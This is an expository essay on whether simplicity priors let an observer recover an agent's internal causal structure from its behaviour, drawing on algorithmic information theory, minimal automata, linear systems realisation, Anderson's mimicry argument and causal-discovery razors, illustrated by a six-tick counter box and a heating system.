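# Simplicity priors and the identifiability of an agent's causal structure from behaviour

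## What an observer of behaviour wants to know

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to infer the mechanism that produces it. Many mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not single one out. A common proposal, a form of Occam's razor, is to choose the simplest mechanism that fits. The question of identifiability is whether this choice leads to the agent's actual mechanism, and what else the observer must assume for it to do so. The question arises whenever people infer internal mechanisms from behaviour, as they do when testing circuits or studying human preferences.

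Suppose a sealed box receives the ticks of a clock and closes a switch on every sixth tick. Calling it an agent is a stretch, but it has an input and an output, which is enough to start with. The box might contain one counter that runs from zero to five and starts again, or two counters, one cycling through two values and the other through three, that close the switch whenever both are at zero. It might also contain a wheel that turns but connects to nothing. Nobody looking from the outside could tell these boxes apart.

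### Three levels of knowledge

An observer who knows what the box would do in every circumstance knows its policy, written π, which is the full map from what an agent observes to what it does. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the policy and nothing more. No finite record is enough to establish it. A record of sixty ticks with ten firings, for example, would look the same if the box stopped firing at tick sixty-one, so black-box knowledge requires either some extrapolation or the freedom to run the box in every situation.

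White-box knowledge means knowing the modules of the algorithm that produces the policy and how those modules connect, but not what they mean. A programmer has this knowledge of a program if they have its complete source code with every name replaced by random letters. Structured white-box knowledge, a term from the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, adds correct tags to the modules. A tag is a label for a module's role, such as "beliefs" or "preferences". For the box, the tags would only identify one part as counting and another as idle, but for a person they are most of what anyone wants to know.

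Two separate inferences connect these levels. The first, from behaviour to mechanism, is difficult because many mechanisms produce the same policy. The second, from mechanism to roles, can fail even when the observer knows the whole mechanism. If two modules both take in observations and both feed a module that selects actions, an observer can call either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the structure of the diagram. Armstrong's 2020 argument about simplicity and tags starts from this ambiguity.

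Observers sometimes also want to know the causal model of the world that guides the agent's actions. Suppose the switch opens a valve over a bed of seedlings. A gardener who worked the valve by hand would have some model of how water changes the soil and how the soil changes growth, and would water differently in different soil. That model describes the garden, whereas a wiring diagram describes the gardener's brain or the inside of the box. The box might water at all the right times without having any such model.

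The word "model" causes confusion here because it can also mean shared information, which falls short of a causal model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) counts a regulator, a device that keeps some quantity under control, as containing a model of its world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of that world. A box whose firing period matched the soil's drying time to a great many decimal places would qualify, because box and soil would have a long number in common, even if no part of the box represented what water does to soil.

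### Causal graphs, interventions and identifiability

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. An arrow runs from X to Y if changing X would change Y while every other variable in the diagram stayed fixed. The same kind of diagram can describe the inside of the box (clock, counters, switch) or the garden (valve, moisture, growth), which is one reason it is easy to confuse a question about the agent with a question about its world.

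The arrows matter because they imply how a system responds to interventions. An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its mechanism, from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If someone jams the counter of two at zero, the box with two counters starts to fire on every third tick. The box with one counter has no such part to jam. Two boxes with the same policy can therefore respond differently to tampering, and the policy describes only how they behave without it.

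Let M be the set of mechanisms the observer is willing to consider, and let B(m) be the data that mechanism m would produce if the observer could watch forever. The mechanism is identifiable from those data if, for any m and m′ in M, B(m) = B(m′) only when m and m′ are the same mechanism. If two different mechanisms in M produce the same data, longer observation cannot distinguish them, because B(m) is already defined for unlimited observation.

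Hardly anything is identifiable in so strict a sense. Even a counter with positions labelled 0 to 5 and one with positions labelled a to f count as different mechanisms, although the difference in labels doesn't matter. The usual claim is therefore weaker. A mechanism m is identifiable *up to* some class of differences if B(m) = B(m′) only when m and m′ differ in ways that the observer has declared harmless in advance. Which differences are harmless depends on what the observer wants to know. For someone who only wants to know when the switch will close, every difference between boxes with the same policy is harmless, so there is nothing to find out beyond the policy. Someone who has to repair the box will not treat all of those differences as harmless.

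Assumptions help by shrinking M. An observer who already knows that the box holds a single counter, which moves one place per tick and fires once per turn, can work out from behaviour that the counter has six positions. Without these assumptions, the observer could not work this out from the same record. Assumptions about the roles or properties of an agent's parts are called structural assumptions, and they have to come from a source other than the agent's behaviour.

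### The simplicity prior

A simplicity prior is a different kind of addition. It leaves every mechanism in M and gives those with shorter descriptions, fewer states or fewer arrows a higher probability before any evidence comes in. The most general version counts bits. Fix a programming language U, and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

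K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, recounts. The version now standard, from the 1970s, requires each program to mark its own end, so that no program is the opening stretch of another. With that rule the quantities 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs that halt, come to at most 1, and they can serve as probabilities. They also have a simple reading: 2^(−|p|) is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses spells out p. The prior on a hypothesis h follows the same pattern:

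P(h) ∝ 2^(−K(h))

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior weight, so if one hypothesis has a description d bits shorter than another, the odds in its favour are 2^d to 1. A difference of ten bits, little more than one character of ordinary text, gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and twenty bits give odds of more than a million to 1.

Evidence does not change these odds when both hypotheses fit it equally well. Ruffini works out the case in which a program either outputs the observed string x or does not. Programs that output something else get probability zero, and each remaining program p gets probability 2^(−|p|)/m(x), where m(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all the remaining programs. The ratio between two remaining programs is still 2^d, because m(x) cancels. If two mechanisms have the same policy, the observer's final preference between them therefore comes entirely from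 the prior.

The shortest program does not necessarily hold most of the probability. Ruffini's bounds guarantee it a minimum share that does not shrink as x grows longer, but the size of that share depends on the language. Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because no program computes K for every x (Bédard's notes include the standard proof). In practice, people replace K with a measure such as the number of states in a machine or arrows in a graph.

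### How much the language matters

K depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits the damage: for any two suitable universal languages U and V there is a constant b such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b for every x

This is because a program in V also runs in U if it is preceded by an interpreter for V, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. Bédard gives the example of LISP and Python, and says that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

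The choice of language can matter for a small device. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but a six-tick counter should take far fewer than hundreds of bits to describe. Changing the language can shift the complexity of each hypothesis by b bits, so it can shift the gap between two hypotheses by as much as 2b. If b is 100, a hypothesis that leads by ten bits in one language could trail by 190 in another. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which is about short sequences, treats this dependence on language as a fundamental problem and points out that, in the extreme case, any given sequence is minimally complex on some machine.

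Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows the effect with a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations are different, the second program is shorter. The usual defence is that observers who start from different languages come to make the same predictions as the evidence grows. Neth objects that computable approximations to the prior, the only kind anyone could use, do not always converge in this way. Even when they do, convergence in predictions does not solve the identification problem. Two observers who favour different mechanisms with the same policy already agree on every prediction, so nothing they see will make them agree on the mechanism.

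### Predicting well and finding the mechanism

Much of simplicity's good reputation comes from prediction, and a dispute in learning theory helps to show how far that reputation extends. In Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a learner receives m examples, drawn independently from a fixed source and classified by an unknown rule f. It succeeds if, with high probability, it returns a rule h that disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of new cases. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a learner can succeed by returning any fairly short rule that fits the examples. They named such learners Occam algorithms, and many readers took the theorem as a vindication of Occam's razor.

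The proof depends on the number of rules the learner considers, and shortness matters only because there are few short rules. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting all m examples. If the learner considers only C rules, the chance that any such rule fits all the examples is at most C(1 − ε)^m. With a thousand rules, an ε of one per cent and two thousand examples, this bound is about two in a million.

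Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) gives a parallel theorem for a learner that considers the C *most complex* rules. The reasoning that supposedly supports Occam's razor would then also support an "Anti-Occam's Razor". In Herrmann's view, learning works when the learner restricts the set of rules and the restricted set still contains a good approximation to the truth.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, dispute the construction because a rule can have infinitely many representations of ever greater length, so there may be no most complex rules to choose. They also point out that an arbitrary set of C rules may leave out the target and everything close to it, whereas a learner that starts with the shortest rules can raise the length limit until the target is included, which is an advantage for someone who knows little about f.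 But they accept Herrmann's conclusion that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler rules more likely to be true, and they describe the preference for short rules as a pragmatic way to organise the search. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a version of the razor from the same body of theory, but there too the better guarantees depend on the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses, which doesn't rank the hypotheses within it.

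For the box, the theory's definition of success matters more than the outcome of the dispute. A PAC learner only has to agree with f on inputs, not reproduce the way f works. Keinath-Esmail and Louis mention a case that shows the difference. Some rules have the form of a few "ands" joined by "or", such as (a and b) or (c and d). Finding a rule of that form that fits the examples is, in general, computationally intractable. Yet every such rule has an equivalent made of "ors" joined by "and", here (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d), and a learner can predict well by searching for rules of this second form instead of the form in which the rule was written.

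The best-supported argument for simplicity in science has a similar limit, because it applies only when the data are noisy. Complex models tend to fit the noise along with the pattern, and then they predict badly. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, distinguishes the use of parsimony to guard against noise from an "ideal" use, where noise is not the problem, and finds strong support in scientific practice only for the first. McIntyre's target is the appeal to parsimony in philosophy, but the distinction also applies to the box. An observer who knows the whole policy has no noise to guard against. Two counters fit the firings exactly as well as one, so an observer who prefers the single counter needs another reason to think that the builder used it.

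## The smallest machine that fits the behaviour, 1956–2008

A preference for the smallest mechanism can narrow the candidates to one when the mechanism is a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed list of internal states, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input, and a rule that gives the output. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine of this kind by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Under fairly mild conditions, only one machine with the fewest possible states produces a given behaviour, apart from the names of its states.

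### Merging states that no experiment can separate

In Moore's machines, the output depends only on the current state. Two states are equivalent if any sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs whichever of the two the machine started in. Merging equivalent states and removing any that the machine can never enter gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour.

A mechanical procedure finds the equivalent states. If the six-tick box holds a counter with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, that closes the switch at 0 and at 6, the procedure first groups the positions by output, putting 0 and 6 in one group and the other ten in another. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members move into different groups on the next tick. Of the ten, only 5 and 11 move to a position that closes the switch, so they form their own group. Positions 4 and 10 separate in the same way, then 3 and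 9, then 2 and 8, which leaves 1 and 7. No group splits after that, and treating each of the six pairs as one state gives the ordinary counter from 0 to 5.

The result is unique except for the names of its states. Suppose two machines behave identically from their starting states, and neither has equivalent states or states it can never enter. Each state of one machine can be reached by some series of inputs, and the same inputs lead the other machine to a state with the same future. No other state of that machine has this future, because it has no equivalent states. The states of the two machines therefore pair off one to one, with matching outputs and transitions.

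John Myhill and Anil Nerode reached the same conclusion in the late 1950s without starting from a machine. They compared histories, or sequences of past inputs. Two histories are equivalent if every further sequence of inputs produces the same outputs after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest machine has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories, and a finite machine can produce the behaviour only if the number of classes is finite. A history of the six-tick box is a number of ticks. Four ticks and ten ticks are equivalent because both leave two ticks before the next firing. In general, two histories are equivalent when their lengths differ by a multiple of six. That makes six classes, so every box with this policy has at least six states.

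All of this assumes that the observer knows the complete behaviour. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, a different machine would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish the two. A known limit on the number of states removes the problem. A box that fires normally for sixty ticks and then stops for good needs more than sixty states, because it has to count that far. A box known to have at most twenty states must return to an earlier state within twenty ticks and repeat itself from then on, so a record of sixty ticks is long enough to show what it repeats.

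Even with a limit, the experiment can be impractically long when the machine accepts several inputs. Moore's example was a combination lock. A lock that opens after the right six digits and starts again after a wrong one needs only a handful of states, but someone who doesn't know the combination may have to try a million before they can tell the lock from a box that never opens.

The result also depends on the machine being deterministic. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next states for the same state and input, and the classical theory does not guarantee a unique smallest machine. *Finite Nondeterministic Automata* restores uniqueness by defining indistinguishable states differently, but that construction requires information about the machine's interior, whereas responses alone are enough in the deterministic case.

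### The same result for linear systems

Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, proved a counterpart in the early 1960s for systems whose state is a list of continuously changing numbers. A linear system obeys the equations

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the input and y the output, and A, B and C are matrices of fixed numbers. What the experimenter can learn from inputs and outputs is the transfer function, which gives the system's response to every input when it starts from rest:

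G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B

The transfer function G corresponds to an agent's policy. A set of matrices A, B and C that produces G is a *realisation* of G, and it is minimal if no realisation has fewer state variables. Kalman showed that a realisation is minimal exactly when the inputs can steer the state anywhere and the outputs reveal what the state was. The corresponding conditions for a machine are that it can enter every state and that no two of its states are equivalent.

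Any two minimal realisations of the same G differ only by a change of coordinates. Some invertible matrix T turns one into the other:

x → Tx, A → TAT⁻¹, B → TB, C → CT⁻¹

When the new matrices are put into the formula for G, every T cancels, so G stays the same. The change of coordinates is like describing a position by distances north and east instead of along two diagonal roads. It alters neither the size of the smallest system nor the rates at which the system's disturbances grow or die away. Both are therefore facts about the system's behaviour, as the number six is for the box.

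### One machine, three wirings

Renaming a machine's states doesn't affect predictions of its behaviour, but it can change the causal graph. In the six-tick box, for example, the switch closes when the counters of two and three both stand at zero. The builder could have connected these counters in at least three ways. Each might move independently on every tick. The counter of two might move on every tick and push the counter of three forward one place each time it returns to zero, as the seconds on a digital clock carry into the minutes. Or the counter of three might move on every tick and carry into the counter of two. The table shows the positions, with the counter of two written first.

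| Tick | Independent | Two carries into three | Three carries into two | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | closed |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | open |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | open |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | open |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | open |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | open |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | closed |

Each device enters all six of its states, and no two of those states are equivalent. All three devices are therefore minimal, and by Moore's theorem they are the same machine with its states labelled differently. But the graph of the independent counters has no arrow between them, while the second device's graph has an arrow from the counter of two to the counter of three, and the third's has an arrow in the opposite direction.

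Tampering would tell the three devices apart, but it would take two experiments. If the counter of two is jammed at zero, the independent counters and the device in which three carries into two both fire on every third tick. In the device in which two carries into three, the counter of three receives no more carries and stops where it is, so the switch either stays closed or never closes again. If the counter of three is jammed at zero instead, the independent counters and the device in which two carries into three both fire on every second tick, while the device in which three carries into two freezes.

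Moore's theorem treats each state as a single named thing, whereas a causal graph describes it as a combination of variables. The six states can be split into a two-valued variable and a three-valued variable in more than one way. After one tick, the box is at "1, 1" if its counters are independent and at "1, 0" if the counter of two carries into the counter of three, so these are two names for the same state. Moore's theorem allows this renaming, even though it changes the reading of the counter of three. Both designs have six states, so counting states cannot decide between them. Counting arrows would favour the independent counters, but a builder used to making clocks would probably have used a carry.

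Simplicity is therefore enough to recover the table of states from behaviour, but not the connections between modules. The claim in the later debate about tags that simplicity is enough to get from a black box to a white box is only partly true.

A change of coordinates does the same thing to a linear system. In the matrix A, the entry in row i and column j gives the direct effect of variable j on the rate of change of variable i, so each non-zero entry off the diagonal is an arrow. Take two variables that respond to the same input and die away at different rates, with their sum as the output:

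ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + u, y = x₁ + x₂

There is no arrow between x₁ and x₂. Now describe the same system by x₁ and the sum z = x₁ + x₂. The equation for x₁ stays as it was, and the other becomes

ż = x₁ − 2z + 2u, y = z

which has an arrow from x₁, the slower variable, to z, which now has the faster rate of decay. Describing the system by z and x₂ instead gives ż = −z − x₂ + 2u, with an arrow from the faster variable to the slower one. All three descriptions are minimal and have the same transfer function. The decay rates 1 and 2 appear in each of them, because TAT⁻¹ preserves those rates. It doesn't preserve zeros, and the zeros in A are what record that one variable has no direct effect on another.

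### Recovering a network from its responses

Part of this freedom exists because nobody can see the internal variables. An observer who measures some of them, and only wants the arrows among those, might hope to do better. Biologists are in this position when they measure the concentrations of a few genes' products in a cell and want to know which genes regulate which. Gonçalves and Warnick (2006), in *Dynamical Structure Functions for the Estimation of LTI Networks with Limited Information*, showed that a perfectly known transfer function still does not settle the matter. (LTI stands for linear and time-invariant, which describes the systems above.)

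One of their examples has a single input u and two measured variables. The variable y₁ follows u with a lag, and y₂ follows u with that lag and then another. The transfer function is

G = [ 1/(s+1), 1/((s+1)(s+2)) ]

In one network that produces this behaviour, u drives y₁ and y₁ drives y₂. In another, u drives both y₁ and a hidden variable x₃, and x₃ drives y₂. The hidden variable has the same lag as y₁, so the two always have the same value if both start from rest. Holding y₁ at zero would stop y₂ from responding in the first network but would not affect y₂ in the second.

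In this example, minimality selects the network without the hidden variable, which needs two states instead of three, even when the real system is the other network. The six-tick box only produced a tie, but here an observer who assumes the smallest machine is the real one can infer an arrow that does not exist. Gonçalves and Warnick decline to assume minimality partly for this reason. They also argue that, because a complex system has few inputs and outputs compared with its states, only networks with a very special structure would be minimal.

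Assuming that the measured variables are the whole system can also produce false arrows. In another of their examples, x₁ affects x₂ by way of a hidden variable, x₂ affects nothing, and both oscillate when the input changes. A linear system of two variables cannot oscillate unless each affects the other, so an investigator who fits a two-variable model to these data will find arrows in both directions.

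To say exactly what is missing, Gonçalves and Warnick eliminate the hidden variables from the equations and keep only the measured signals Y and the inputs U:

Y = QY + PU

An entry of Q describes how one measured variable affects another, either directly or through hidden variables alone, and P describes how the inputs reach the measured variables. The pair Q and P is what they call the dynamical structure of the system. It says less than the full matrices A, B and C and more than the transfer function, to which it is related by

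(I − Q)G = P

With p measured variables and m inputs, this gives pm equations. P has pm unknown entries and Q has p² − p, since its diagonal is zero by definition. There are therefore p² − p more unknowns than equations, or two for two measured variables and ninety for ten. Data about G can never rule out the solution Q = 0 and P = G, in which the measured variables depend only on the inputs and not on one another.

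The missing facts have to come from knowledge of the network. When there are as many inputs as measured variables and the investigator knows nothing about Q, the 2006 theorem says that reconstruction is possible if and only if each input controls its own measured variable and reaches the others only through it. P is then diagonal, and with H = G⁻¹ the arrows follow directly:

Qᵢⱼ = −Hᵢⱼ / Hᵢᵢ

The experimenter needs a separate input for each variable and has to know which input acts on which variable. Knowing in advance that certain causal links are absent can make some of these inputs unnecessary. Having more than p inputs helps only by giving the experimenter more candidates from which to choose the right p.

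Even when an experimenter can control the measured variables, the quality of the data still matters. Gonçalves and Warnick describe a system of three variables that all affect one another, of which the experimenter measures and controls two. If the experimenter pushes steadily on one of these two, the other eventually returns to where it started, because the direct effect and the effect through the hidden variable cancel. The connection is visible only in how the variables move before the system settles.

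Gonçalves and Warnick (2008), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for dynamical structure reconstruction of LTI networks*, state the negative result more strongly. In general, even a perfect transfer function does not reveal which arrows exist, let alone how strong they are. They also fully characterise the additional information required for reconstruction, without relying on sparsity (few arrows) or minimality (few states), which they call ad hoc. Howes, Eccleston and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamical structure analysis of sparsity and minimality heuristics*, examine those two shortcuts for biochemical networks. They point out that the usual system identification process does not generate the information required for reconstruction, though an investigator can obtain it with limited further work.

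Adebayo, Southwick and colleagues (2012) note in *Dynamical Structure Function Identifiability Conditions Enabling Signal Structure Reconstruction* that the dependencies between measured variables are among the weakest notions of structure available, and that even these cannot be recovered without prior structural information. Some coordinate changes preserve the dependencies, and Leung and Warnick work out which ones in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on State Transformations that Preserve the Causal Structure*. But Kalman's theorem permits every invertible coordinate change T, including all those that change the dependencies.

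### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s psychologists were arguing about a problem with the same structure. When people imagine a scene, they may be using something like a picture (a spatial array of points) or a set of abstract statements about the scene, which psychologists call propositions. Experimenters on both sides offered behavioural evidence. John Anderson replied in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that such evidence could not decide the question, because a representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that operate on it, and a difference in process can always offset a difference in representation.

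The proof uses three processes. Encoding, e, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. A transformation, t, turns one internal representation into another. Decoding, d, turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival form of representation, and let f be a one-to-one translation from the original form into the rival one, with an inverse f⁻¹ that a machine could compute. Reading each product from right to left, define

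e* = f e, t* = f t f⁻¹, d* = d f⁻¹

The rival system encodes the stimulus in its own form. To transform a representation, it translates it back into the original form, applies t, and translates the result forward again. To respond, it translates the representation back and applies d. The translations cancel, so the two systems give identical responses. These are Kalman's formulas in different notation, with encoding changing as B does, the transformation as A does, and decoding as C does.

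Anderson analysed an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture model, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of line segments with their lengths, the angles between them, and their angles to the letter's axis. The formal recipe for t* would convert this list into a grid, turn the grid and convert it back. Anderson noticed that these conversions are unnecessary because turning the letter changes only its angles to the upright. The propositional model can change those numbers directly, in small steps that match the grid's rotation.

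The mimic can also match reaction times. It goes through the same sequence of steps as the original, so it takes the same total time if each step takes the same time. If t* really has to translate back and forth, it must run faster to keep up. Anderson accepts this, arguing that nobody knew enough physiology to rule it out.

Anderson's proof shows that some mimic exists, but not whether the simplest mimic is more or less complicated than the original. Parsimony and efficiency might therefore help to establish whether the mind uses one code for everything or separate codes for words and images. Without decisive physiological data, though, Anderson did not expect them to establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional.

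This argument depends heavily on the translation f, which Hayes-Roth (1978) challenged in *Distinguishing theories of representation*. Hayes-Roth held that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and listed as one fallacy the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The objection has some force, because a representation that discards colour cannot mimic one that keeps and uses it, since no f can restore what is missing. Anderson had already conceded that the theorem excludes such cases, but argued that propositions can express everything a picture contains. The theorem therefore covers rivals that preserve the same distinctions, which may or may not include the theories psychologists propose.

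Zenon Pylyshyn, who had criticised the picture theory, answered Anderson in *Psychological Review* in 1979. He argued that matching responses is too weak a standard for a theory of mental processes, and that timing and other evidence about the intermediate steps narrow the choice. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn's surveys of 1978 and 1981 treat "relative complexity evidence", or evidence of how a task's difficulty varies from case to case, as the main evidence of this sort. For example, people take longer over a letter the further it is tilted. A grid that turns in small steps would explain this, but a program that stores the tilt as a number could reset it in one operation, so the small steps have to be added by hand to fit the timing.

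Anderson thought the small steps were no more arbitrary in one model than in the other. Which model is right depends on what the mind can do in a single operation, and reaction times alone do not reveal that. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that relative complexity evidence cannot settle which rival model is right unless the states of a model correlate with types of brain state.

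The six-tick box shows how much timing can add. Suppose the counters take a moment to move and a carry happens only after the counter that sends it has moved. In the device where two carries into three, the second tick returns the counter of two to zero while the counter of three is still at zero, so a fast enough switch closes for an instant before the carry arrives. In the device where three carries into two, this false closure happens on the third tick. An observer with a good enough instrument could therefore tell these two devices apart without opening the box. But independent counters also close the switch for an instant on the third tick if the counter of two is slower to move, and the rest of their timing can match that of the device where three carries into two. So the observer has to know how fast the counters are to infer the wiring from these brief closures.

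## Choosing a causal graph by simplicity, 1991–2018

The wiring of the six-tick box was hard to recover partly because nobody could see its counters. Causal discovery, the study of how to infer causal graphs from data, usually starts with an easier problem, in which the investigator measures every variable of interest many times and wants to know which directly affect which. Many graphs still fit such data, and since the early 1990s researchers have used versions of Occam's razor to choose among them. These rules can pick the wrong graph when one part of a system regulates another. This is a serious problem for studying agents, because agents regulate things all the time.

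Most of the theory assumes that the graphs have no loops, so no variable can affect itself, even indirectly, and that no two measured variables share an unmeasured cause. It also assumes that the investigator knows the exact probability of every combination of values, much as an observer with black-box knowledge knows an agent's whole policy.

### Graphs that fit the same data

In a causal graph, a variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others. The *causal Markov condition* links the graph to the data. It requires that, given the values of its parents, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its descendants. The probability of any combination of values then splits into one factor per variable:

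P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paⱼ stands for the values of variable j's parents, so each factor describes the mechanism that produces one variable. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, give a standard reason for accepting the condition. The condition follows if each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another.

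Suppose the valve over the seedlings affects their growth only by changing the moisture of the soil. The graph is a chain, valve → moisture → growth, and it implies that valve and growth are independent given moisture. Among beds with equally moist soil, plants grow no better where the valve was open. But the reversed chain, growth → moisture → valve, implies the same independence, and so does a graph in which moisture affects both of the others. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and the independences in the data do not show which of them is correct. The graphs still differ in what they imply about interventions. Opening the valve by hand would change the plants' growth if the first chain is correct, but not if either of the other graphs is.

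A collider, in which two variables affect a third, is easier to recognise. If the valve runs on a clock and rain also wets the soil, the graph is valve → moisture ← rain. Valve and rain are independent, but they become dependent given moisture, because if the soil is wet and the valve is closed, it has probably rained. Only this graph of the three variables implies that independence and no other, so the data determine the direction of both arrows.

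Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl turned these examples into a general rule. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined. A graph whose only arrow runs from X to Y is therefore equivalent to one whose only arrow runs from Y to X. For this reason, most researchers in the field aim to identify the true graph only up to Markov equivalence.

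### Four razors

Even that aim requires more than the Markov condition, because a complete graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, implies no independences and so fits any data. In *A comparison of three Occam's razors for Markovian causal models*, Zhang (2012) examined three assumptions researchers have used to narrow the choice.

*Faithfulness* requires the true graph to imply every independence in the data. If this condition holds, the independences identify the graph up to Markov equivalence. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour's 1991 PC algorithm relies on this. It first joins every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that it finds independent given some set of the others, and finally looks for colliders to work out the directions of the arrows.

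Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines also stated a much weaker condition, now known as SGS-minimality after their initials. It requires only that removing any arrow from the true graph would violate the Markov condition. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) describes it as fairly safe to assume, particularly if an arrow means that intervening on one variable would change the other. But for every order in which the variables could influence one another, some graph satisfies SGS-minimality, so the condition does little to identify the true graph.

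Pearl's minimality condition rules out a graph if another graph that also satisfies the Markov condition implies all the same independences and at least one more. Zhang showed that, under this condition, if the true graph is not faithful, then no graph is. An investigator could therefore detect any failure of faithfulness by checking whether a faithful graph exists.

The fourth razor, and the most literal, is to choose the graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. Raskutti and Uhler proposed this in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (2013). Their method takes each possible ordering of the variables and draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. It then keeps the orderings that produce the fewest arrows. Their simulations used up to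 eight variables, which have 40,320 possible orderings. In these simulations, the method found the correct links more often than the leading alternatives did.

Raskutti and Uhler proved that this method succeeds if and only if the true graph has fewer arrows than every non-equivalent graph that satisfies the Markov condition. The theorem nearly restates the rule, but they also argue that no method relying on independences alone can succeed under a weaker condition. If a false graph fits with no more arrows than the true one, the data give no reason to choose the true one.

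Forster, Raskutti and colleagues (2018), in *The frugal inference of causal relations*, call the rule *frugality* and compare it with the other three. Every faithful graph is frugal, every frugal graph satisfies Pearl's condition, and every graph that satisfies Pearl's condition is SGS-minimal. When a faithful graph exists, frugality and faithfulness select the same graphs, so the two rules differ only when no graph is faithful. Four cases from the paper show how they behave when the true graph isn't faithful:

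- A bell rings when two fair coins land the same way up. Either coin alone is independent of the bell, although both affect it.
- Intelligence helps people to win a Nobel Prize, and so do networking skills, which some schools teach. Intelligent people tend to choose those schools, but among prizewinners this tendency exactly offsets a negative association between intelligence and schooling.
- Birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk, and the two effects cancel out. The philosopher Germund Hesslow introduced this example in 1976.
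- In a longer version of Hesslow's example, pregnancy raises the risk by way of a chemical in the blood, which the investigator also measures.

| Case | Graphs that are faithful | Graphs with the fewest arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and bell | None | The true graph and two false ones |
| Nobel Prize | None | The true graph |
| Pills, pregnancy and thrombosis | One false graph | The same false graph |
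| Pills, with the blood chemical | None | The true graph and one false one |

(The table treats Markov equivalent graphs as one.) Frugality recovers the true graph in the Nobel case and keeps it among the candidates in two others, whereas faithfulness rules out every graph in all three. In Hesslow's original example, both rules select the same false graph, and nothing in the data reveals the error. Jiji Zhang and Spirtes proved in 2008 that undetectable failures of faithfulness like this one occur only where the true graph has a triangle, three variables that are all joined to one another.

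Forster and colleagues defend frugality on the grounds that graphs with fewer arrows are more testable. Each arrow removed from a complete graph adds one independence that can be checked against the data. This is a reason to find sparse graphs informative, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to be true. In Hesslow's example, the false graph implies one more independence than the true graph does, and that independence holds in the data.

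Counting arrows is also only one way to measure simplicity. A variable with two possible values and four causes, each with two possible values, needs sixteen probabilities, one for each combination of its causes. Four arrows that point to four different variables would need fewer. Lam shows that a graph with fewer arrows can therefore have more parameters than a graph with more arrows, so an algorithm that penalises parameters may reject the graph that frugality selects. *Choosing DAG Models Using Markov and Minimal Edge Count* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2024) still uses the arrow count, combining it with a statistical test of the Markov condition to discard candidate graphs when the true one is unknown.

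### A heater that fools the razors

A heating system can reproduce Hesslow's cancellation by design. Let X be the outdoor temperature, Y the heater's output and Z the room temperature, each measured as a difference from its average. The heater responds to a sensor outside the house, and the room responds to both the heater and the weather:

Y = −2X + e₁

Z = 3Y + 6X + e₂

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent of each other and of X. For simplicity, let X and both noise terms follow bell curves with a variance of 1. The true graph has three arrows, X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z. Putting the first equation into the second gives

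Z = 3(−2X + e₁) + 6X + e₂ = 3e₁ + e₂

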